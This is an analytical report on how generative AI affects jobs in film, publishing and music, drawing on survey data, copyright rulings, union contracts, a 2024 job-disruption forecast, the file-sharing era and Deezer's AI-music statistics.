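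Companies that use AI often use it for tasks far from creative work. Across the economy, AI-using firms most often used it in sales and marketing (52%), while production was among the least common uses. Several film companies in Otis's interviews used AI mainly for email, billing and dealing with suppliers, so a 43% adoption rate in film doesn't mean that 43% of film companies generate images or scripts with it.

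The same survey gives little sign of large job cuts. Bonney and colleagues reported that only 2% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their employment. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 10.1% of AI-using businesses had replaced an employee's task with AI in the previous six months, while 16.1% had replaced existing software or equipment. Of the firms that replaced employees' tasks, 71% replaced only a small number.

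Firms have less reason to mislead in a confidential government survey than in a press release, so these answers deserve some weight. But they cover the whole economy, and only about a tenth of the businesses asked responded. A studio that cut 1,000 jobs would count the same as a bakery that cut one, and a manager who never advertised a vacancy might report no change. Firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it were more likely to report cuts, so the 2% could rise as firms use AI more.

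### Does copyright give firms a reason to hide AI?

American copyright protects only works with a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the rule by naming an AI system as the author of a picture. The Copyright Office refused to register it, a federal appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Court could still take up the question in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

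Most media work involves both people and AI, which makes its copyright status harder to determine. In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office said that copyright can cover AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). The office also concluded that, with current technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn’t Constitute Authorship*, 2025). The practical effect on a studio depends on what it uses AI for.

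| Use of AI | Likely effect on copyright |
|---|---|
| Removing a wire from a filmed stunt | None |
| Adding AI effects to a film made by people | The film keeps its protection, but the effects may have none of their own |
| Suggesting ideas for a script that a person then writes | None |
| Writing a scene from a prompt | No protection for the AI's text |

HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) notes that the Copyright Office gave post-production tools as an example of assistance. Privacy World's *Copyrighting AI-Generated Works Requires Sufficient Human Control Over the Expressive Elements* (2025) covers special effects and brainstorming. Studios therefore have little copyright reason to hide the tasks that Otis's interviewees most often gave to AI.

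The motive is much stronger when AI creates the expression itself, as the dispute over Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* shows. Allen made the picture with the image generator Midjourney, using as many as 600 prompts, and applied for copyright in 2022 without mentioning AI. The Copyright Office already knew that AI was involved because the picture had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the office asked Allen to exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim and denied registration when he refused.

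Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial"* explains that applicants for copyright registration must give up their claim to any AI-generated content beyond a trivial amount. Disclosing AI use can therefore reduce what they own. If Allen's picture had been obscure, the Copyright Office might have registered all of it. Allen sued, and the government told the court in January 2026 that the Midjourney image "is not copyrightable" (U.S. Copyright Office, *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The case was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

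A studio faces a similar risk after registration. If it sued a toy maker for copying a character it had once boasted was designed by AI, the toy maker could argue that the studio never owned the design. But lying to the Copyright Office is also risky, because a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that mattered to the decision. Studios therefore have a much stronger legal incentive to say little about AI in public than to hide it from the office.

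The rule also gives studios a reason not to use AI at all for their most valuable creations. A company that hopes to spend decades selling films, toys and theme park rides based on a character will want a person to design it. Copyright may therefore save some creative jobs, but it may also make the loss of others harder to see.

### How much do firms hide?

There is some direct evidence that studios hold information about AI that they haven't made public. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney for copyright infringement, and a judge ordered them to produce some data on their use of AI, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The judge ruled that Midjourney's broader requests were irrelevant or sought privileged material. Companies resist handing over documents in most lawsuits, so the dispute is only weak evidence of unusual secrecy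 about AI.

The fear of a backlash is easier to document. An art director at a video game studio told Otis that fans are "pretty aggressively not into it", and that the studio doesn't use AI at all. New Oscar rules add to the pressure. Hannan describes how only acting demonstrably performed by humans is eligible, and how the Academy can ask how much of a film people made. The game studio, though, has nothing to hide, because the backlash stopped it from using AI. If many firms react the same way, public hostility protects jobs as well as encouraging secrecy.

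Workers hide their use of AI from employers too. A video editor told Otis, "I could be seen as expendable." An editor who uses AI to finish a five-day job in three days may do better to deliver it on the fifth day, because an employer who knew about the time saved might cut the budget or demand more work. Some workers refuse to use AI because companies trained it on artists' work without paying them. Others, including one 3D animator, refuse because they fear copying someone unknowingly.

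Workers' secrecy matters for Politano's argument because companies can't disclose AI use they don't know about. In the Census survey, 22.6% of businesses said their employees had used AI for work in the previous six months, while 17.9% said they had used it in a business function in the previous two weeks. The periods differ, but some of the gap probably comes from employees using AI on their own initiative, and the survey covers only the use their employers knew about. Hidden use doesn't eliminate jobs immediately, but it means employers may find more to cut later.

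### What companies say about AI

Media companies disclose more about their use of AI when they want to impress investors. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, said in July 2025 that the Argentine series *El Eternauta* had used generative AI to show a building collapsing, and that the sequence took a tenth of the usual time. In a 2026 letter to shareholders, however, Netflix said its AI work centred on advertising and merchandising, according to Otis. Netflix has also bought InterPositive, an AI filmmaking tool, for $600 million, and Amazon MGM has set up an "AI Studio".

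These investments show that the companies expect AI to matter in production, but not how many people it has replaced so far. A $600 million purchase costs as much as a year's pay for 6,000 people earning $100,000 each, but Netflix might have spent the money on something other than staff if it hadn't bought the company.

Media employers have sometimes linked layoffs to technology for reasons other than automation. Business Insider and the Washington Post pointed to falling search traffic, and losing readers to AI answers is different from using AI to write articles.

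Executives outside the creative industries have made much bolder predictions. Gioino lists several, including one by Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers. Mustafa Suleyman, the AI chief at Microsoft, which sells AI, said that most professional work could be automated within 18 months.

An employer may also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Telling investors that AI has made the company more efficient sounds better than admitting that advertisers have left or that managers hired too many people. But in media, replacing workers with AI can anger audiences and unions, so a studio might describe a cut caused by AI as ordinary restructuring. Company statements could therefore overstate or understate AI's effect, and correcting for only one of these biases would be a mistake.

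Staffing per production would be a better guide. Suppose a studio with 300 editors working on 60 series cuts its staff to 200 editors. If it also cuts its output to 40 series, it still has five editors per series, and lower demand explains the whole loss. If it still makes 60 similar series, it has only 3.3 editors per series, and AI becomes a much more likely cause. Studios have these figures but rarely publish them.

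### Union contracts

The Writers Guild's 2023 contract said that AI can't count as a writer, and it required studios to tell writers, but no one else, when material they receive is AI-generated. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many series, which Hannan considers the most meaningful protection against job losses. A staffing minimum can stop a studio from hiring three writers instead of six, which a rule about AI credits wouldn't do.

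The 2023 actors' contract required consent and payment for digital replicas of performers. In the next round of talks, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, sought penalties large enough to cancel the savings from using a fully synthetic performer. The union reached a tentative deal in early May 2026, but its terms were not yet public when Hannan wrote later that month.

Film crews have weaker protection. The contract of IATSE, the union that represents most behind-the-scenes workers, treats members' use of AI as union work. This stops a studio from giving an editor's AI tools to a non-union employee, but it doesn't require the studio to keep an assistant once AI does most of the assistant's tasks. Hannan recommends that IATSE demand staffing minimums in its next negotiations, in 2027.

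These agreements make it less likely that AI directly replaced many unionized screenwriters or actors between 2023 and 2026. They don't protect workers when a studio orders fewer series, and they don't cover most of the illustrators and copywriters who work outside Hollywood.

### The 2024 forecast of 204,000 disrupted jobs

In a January 2024 study for The Animation Guild, CVL Economics forecast that generative AI would disrupt 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026. That figure is close to the losses that Politano and Gioino reported.

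CVL surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries in November and December 2023. It combined their expectations for the next three years with earlier research on which occupations' tasks AI could do. It counted a job as disrupted if AI was likely to affect enough of its tasks for an employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it.

The totals are less alike when split by industry.

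| Industry | Jobs disrupted by 2026, CVL's forecast | Jobs lost, Gioino |
|---|---|---|
| Film, television, animation and music | 120,300 | 120,000 |
| Publishing, broadcasting and streaming | about 31,100 | 69,000 |
| Video games | 52,400 | not counted separately |
| All of these | 203,800 | 189,000 |

The 31,100 is CVL's total minus the industries it reported separately. A quarter of the forecast covers video games, which Gioino's count leaves out. Publishing, broadcasting and streaming lost more than twice as many jobs as CVL expected AI to disrupt. The film figures are almost identical, but much of that loss came before the forecast.

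Even if job losses matched the forecast exactly in every industry, they wouldn't confirm it, because AI can disrupt a job without eliminating it, and jobs can disappear for other reasons. If studios cut 200,000 jobs only because they ordered fewer series, employment would fall by the forecast amount, but CVL would still be wrong about the cause.

The survey answers also suggest that the managers' expectations should not be taken too literally. CVL classed 72% of firms as early adopters, but only 25% had a generative AI programme in place, and the other 47% were planning one or had just begun. Yet 75% of respondents said that AI had already supported the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs in their division. Many of them must have worked at firms that had barely started using generative AI, so they may have been thinking of older software, or of cuts made in anticipation of AI.

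The forecast covers only payroll jobs, and CVL expected a much higher total with freelancers included. That expectation has held up better, since freelance markets provide some of the strongest evidence of displacement.

Employment by occupation would be a better test of the forecast than total employment. About a third of the film and television managers expected AI to displace sound editors and 3D modellers within three years, while only about 15% expected this for illustrators and animators. If AI caused the losses as these managers expected, jobs for sound editors and modellers should have fallen much further than jobs for carpenters and drivers on the same productions.

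## Does the music industry's experience of file sharing offer a guide?

The music industry's recovery from file sharing offers little comfort to most people losing creative jobs now. The recovery took more than 20 years, is still incomplete after adjusting for inflation, and depended partly on fans paying to see the musicians whose songs they had copied. AI-generated songs don't create that demand for live shows. Fully AI-generated music still makes up a very small share of listening on the streaming service Deezer, partly because of Deezer's own policies.

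### Napster and the price of music

Politano looked to the history of recorded music to explore how AI might affect the arts. Napster, a free program launched in June 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The metal band Metallica found unreleased tracks on it, along with copies of albums that cost $15 in stores.

Record companies sued Napster in December 1999, and Metallica followed in April 2000. Politano wrote that the plaintiffs "easily won", which is roughly right. The record companies' case shut the service down in July 2001, although Metallica settled. The victory didn't protect the price of music, because listeners moved to other file-sharing programs, many of which had no central service for a court to close.

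Streaming services such as Spotify then offered huge catalogues for a small monthly fee. Spotify's American subscription has cost $12.99 a month since February 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025* (2026). A $15 album from 2000 would cost at least $27 in today's money, so a month of access to nearly all recorded music costs less than half what one album did.

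In Politano's account, this forced musicians to change how they earned a living. They increasingly used recordings to advertise concerts and merchandise, and their tours grew longer.

### Did the money come back?

Politano was wrong to claim that streaming revenue "pales in comparison" with CD-era sales even before adjusting for inflation. Americans spent $14.6 billion on recorded music in 1999, the peak year of the CD era. In 2024, streaming alone brought in $14.9 billion out of a total of $17.7 billion, according to the *2024 Year-End Revenue Report* (Bass, 2025) from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group.

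The mistake may come from comparing wholesale revenue with retail revenue. The RIAA now reports wholesale revenue, which is what record companies receive, instead of what customers pay. Its *Year End Revenue 2025* (2026) puts wholesale streaming revenue at $9.5 billion, about a third less than the 1999 retail total. But CDs' wholesale value was about 63% of their retail value in 2024. If the ratio was the same in 1999, that year's wholesale total was around $9 billion, and streaming has roughly matched it.

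Politano's broader point holds after adjusting for inflation. According to Billboard figures quoted in ETCentric's *Streaming Drives U.S. Recorded Music to Record $17 Billion*, the industry's 1999 revenue was worth $26.9 billion in 2023 prices, compared with revenue of $17.1 billion in 2023. Even with streaming, the industry was 36% smaller than at its 1999 peak.

The slump was also deep and long. Fortune (2017) reported that streaming brought in $3.9 billion in 2016, or 51% of revenue, which implies a total of about $7.6 billion, half the 1999 level before adjusting for inflation. Revenue didn't pass the 1999 figure until 2021, and since then it has grown little faster than prices. RAIN News' *Streaming reached 100M subscriptions in 2024; $17.7 billion retail value (RIAA)* described the industry's revenue as roughly flat from 2021 to 2024 after inflation, and in 2025 revenue grew by 3.1%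 while prices rose by 2.7%.

This timescale matters for jobs because an industry can adapt successfully without helping many of the people who worked in it when the trouble began. A recording engineer who was 35 in 1999 was 57 by the time revenue recovered, even without adjusting for inflation.

### Who gained from concerts?

Concert income is very unevenly shared. The economist Alan Krueger calculated that the top 1% of performers took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 56% in 2003. File sharing can't explain all of that increase, since Napster appeared only near the end of the period. But musicians who lost record sales were turning to concerts, where most of the money already went to a few stars.

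Schrecker describes a similar concentration in recorded music and books. Taylor Swift, who released her first album in 2006, filled the top ten of the American singles chart with each of her last three albums. Schrecker argues that the internet made entertainment nearly free and shrank profits, so labels, studios and publishers now prefer established names to newcomers. If AI lowers prices further, well-known artists would probably cope much better than people at the start of their careers.

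Growth in performing arts jobs is weak evidence that musicians made up their losses, because most of those jobs don't belong to musicians.

### BookTok

Politano's more hopeful example is BookTok, whose short videos recommending books helped revive sales. The Point, an American magazine, reported that about 59 million print books sold in the United States in 2024, or one in 13, "could be tied" to such videos. In early 2023, when the overall market shrank by 1%, sales of books by authors popular on BookTok were 43% above their 2022 level.

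These figures probably overstate what BookTok added. Someone who buys a novel because of a video might otherwise have bought a different one. The American book market grew by 21% between 2019 and 2023, after growing by 3% to 4% before the pandemic. If that earlier figure is an annual rate, four more years of it would have produced growth of 13% to 17% without BookTok. Lockdowns also gave people more time to read, so BookTok can't account for all of the remaining 4 to 8 percentage points.

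The effect on jobs is even harder to find. Book publishers' payrolls shrank much less after 2022 than those of newspapers or magazines, and BookTok may have helped limit the fall. But publishers can sell far more copies of a popular novel without hiring another editor. Schrecker notes that Penguin, HarperCollins and Hachette all closed or merged young-adult imprints within 15 months in the 2020s, even though BookTok was thriving.

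Some of the new work went to the people making BookTok videos. Many large accounts charge $2,000 for a video, and twice that if the publisher wants to reuse it. AI could likewise create paid work outside the industries where jobs disappear, and the payroll figures for publishing would not include it.

AI could have similar unforeseen benefits for other arts, as Politano suggested. Few people expected a video app to sell novels. But the harms are also hard to predict. A publisher in 2022 who worried about AI-written articles might not have guessed that AI answers in search engines would take readers away first.

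### Copies and new songs

File sharing made copies of existing music free, while AI makes new music cheap. This is the main weakness of the analogy.

Someone who downloaded a Metallica album in 2000 still wanted to hear Metallica. The band might lose a $15 sale but gain a fan who later bought a concert ticket and a T-shirt. Napster also could not replace the people who made the album. Somebody still had to write, play, record and mix the next one, even if the budget was smaller.

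Suppose a café owner replaces recordings by a jazz trio with AI-generated jazz. The trio loses royalties, and customers no longer discover it there. If the café had been commissioning original music, musicians would also have lost the work of composing and recording it. Cheap copies make it harder for musicians to charge for their work, but AI-generated music can also remove the reason to hire them.

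The analogy works better for things that remain scarce. When recordings became almost free, people still paid for concerts by particular bands and for physical objects such as records. Americans bought 46.8 million vinyl records in 2025, and vinyl revenue rose for the 19th year in a row. AI could similarly raise the value of live performance, handmade work and a trusted name. The effect has limits, though, as vinyl still provides only 9% of recorded music revenue.

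### Workers with nothing to perform

Most of the lost jobs in Politano's analysis belonged to people who can't go on tour, although some of them, such as lighting technicians, carpenters, camera operators and sound engineers, can work on concerts. But live entertainment can't employ nearly all the former film crews. It added only a little over half as many jobs in four years as film lost, and its payrolls shrank in the latest year.

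Illustrators have a closer equivalent to merchandise. They can sell prints and originals or attend conventions, and one artist in the survey by Jiang and colleagues had gained customers who wanted handmade work. These options suit illustrators with a recognizable style and a following, but do little for someone who draws textbook diagrams, because readers don't know the illustrator's name and the publisher cares mainly about price and accuracy.

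Editors have even less to sell directly, because they work on other people's books and films. Their best hope may be more projects. *Creative Markets are being Swamped* (McLennan, 2026) quotes Publishers Weekly figures showing that American book output rose by 32% in 2025, to more than 4 million titles. Self-published titles grew from 2.5 million to more than 3.5 million, while traditionally published ones rose by only 6.6%. The totals count some books more than once, because each format can have its own ISBN.

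If even one in 20 of the extra million self-published titles had a paid editor, there would be 50,000 more editing jobs, each lasting a few days or weeks. But authors who draft with AI can also use it to edit, and the fall in freelance writing work gives little reason for optimism.

### How much AI music do people play?

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes unusually detailed figures on AI music because its software detects fully AI-generated tracks. The October figures come from Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) and the April figures from its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026).

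| | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI tracks uploaded per day | almost 75,000 | nearly 90,000 |
| Share of uploads | about 44% | more than 50% on peak days |
| Share of streams | 1% to 3% | 1% to 3% |

Uploads of AI tracks rose by about a fifth in six months without any clear change in AI's share of listening. Real demand is probably lower than that share of 1% to 3%, because up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically upload thousands of tracks and collect royalties by using software to play them. If 85% of the streams are still fake, genuine listening to AI music is about 0.15% to 0.45% of the total.

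The gap between uploads and streams is weaker evidence against AI music than it seems. New tracks compete with decades of older music, and most new tracks by human musicians also attract few listeners. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and credits these measures for their low share of streams. AI music could do better on a service that recommends it.

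McLennan (2026), in *Lessons about Value and AI from the Digital Revolution*, argues that the flood of AI work makes human artists harder to find and dilutes their pay. (He also writes that AI uploads now outnumber human ones, but Deezer reports this only for peak days.) Pay can be diluted even if people listen to as much human music as before, because streaming services usually divide a pool of money according to each track's share of streams. If the pool is $70 million and AI tracks account for 3% of streams, human artists and their labels receive $67.9 million instead of all of it.

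The current loss is probably small. Streaming services took in $20.4 billion worldwide in 2024 and passed about 70% of it, or $14.3 billion, to artists and labels, according to Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, who study the economics of music. If every service had Deezer's listening pattern and caught all the fraud, AI tracks would receive roughly $20 million to $65 million of those payments. If no service caught any fraud, the upper figure would be about $430 million, or 3% of the payments.

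An industry study that Deezer took part in was much more pessimistic, estimating that nearly 25% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. Revenue at risk won't necessarily be lost, and Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits from concern about AI music. But a small share in 2026 doesn't rule out a large one two years later.

Deezer's figures suggest that listeners had not yet abandoned human musicians by late 2026. They are much weaker evidence about work for composers who write for advertisements, games or corporate videos, where a client chooses the music and the audience barely notices it. American record companies' income from licensing recordings for such uses fell by only 1.3% in 2025, but that figure mostly reflects music by established artists, and AI probably threatens cheap background music more.

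### Does it matter who made the song?

Listeners often can't recognize AI music. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from one human one. Random guessing should have produced more than 3% correct answers, so people may have believed the AI songs were human rather than just being unsure.

In a 2024 experiment, Friedrichsen and colleagues varied whether listeners heard human or AI songs and whether they were told which kind they were hearing. Listeners rated the AI songs higher on average, but they were less interested in hearing a song again and less willing to pay for it when told it was AI-generated. Most of this effect came from pop listeners, and an earlier experiment with electronic dance music found that labels made no difference to ratings. Audience loyalty may therefore protect pop singers more than dance producers.

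*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications (2025)* found that listeners' preferences followed whether they believed a person or AI had composed a piece, even when they were wrong. Participants who strongly opposed AI in music preferred AI pieces 66.7% of the time when they thought a person had composed them. But participants judged human music more effective for its emotional purpose, by 58.9% to 33.9%, so the evidence on quality is mixed.

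These preferences can protect jobs only if people know what they are hearing. In a November survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, Deezer (2026) and the polling firm Ipsos found that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track. Many people listen to AI music without knowing it, although the two groups aren't the same and one track in a large library doesn't show a change of taste.

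The survey also suggests that audiences would protect some workers more than others. It found that 54% thought it unacceptable for their favorite artist to use AI to create a whole track with little human involvement. But 45% found it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, which is the work of producers and sound engineers whose names few listeners know.
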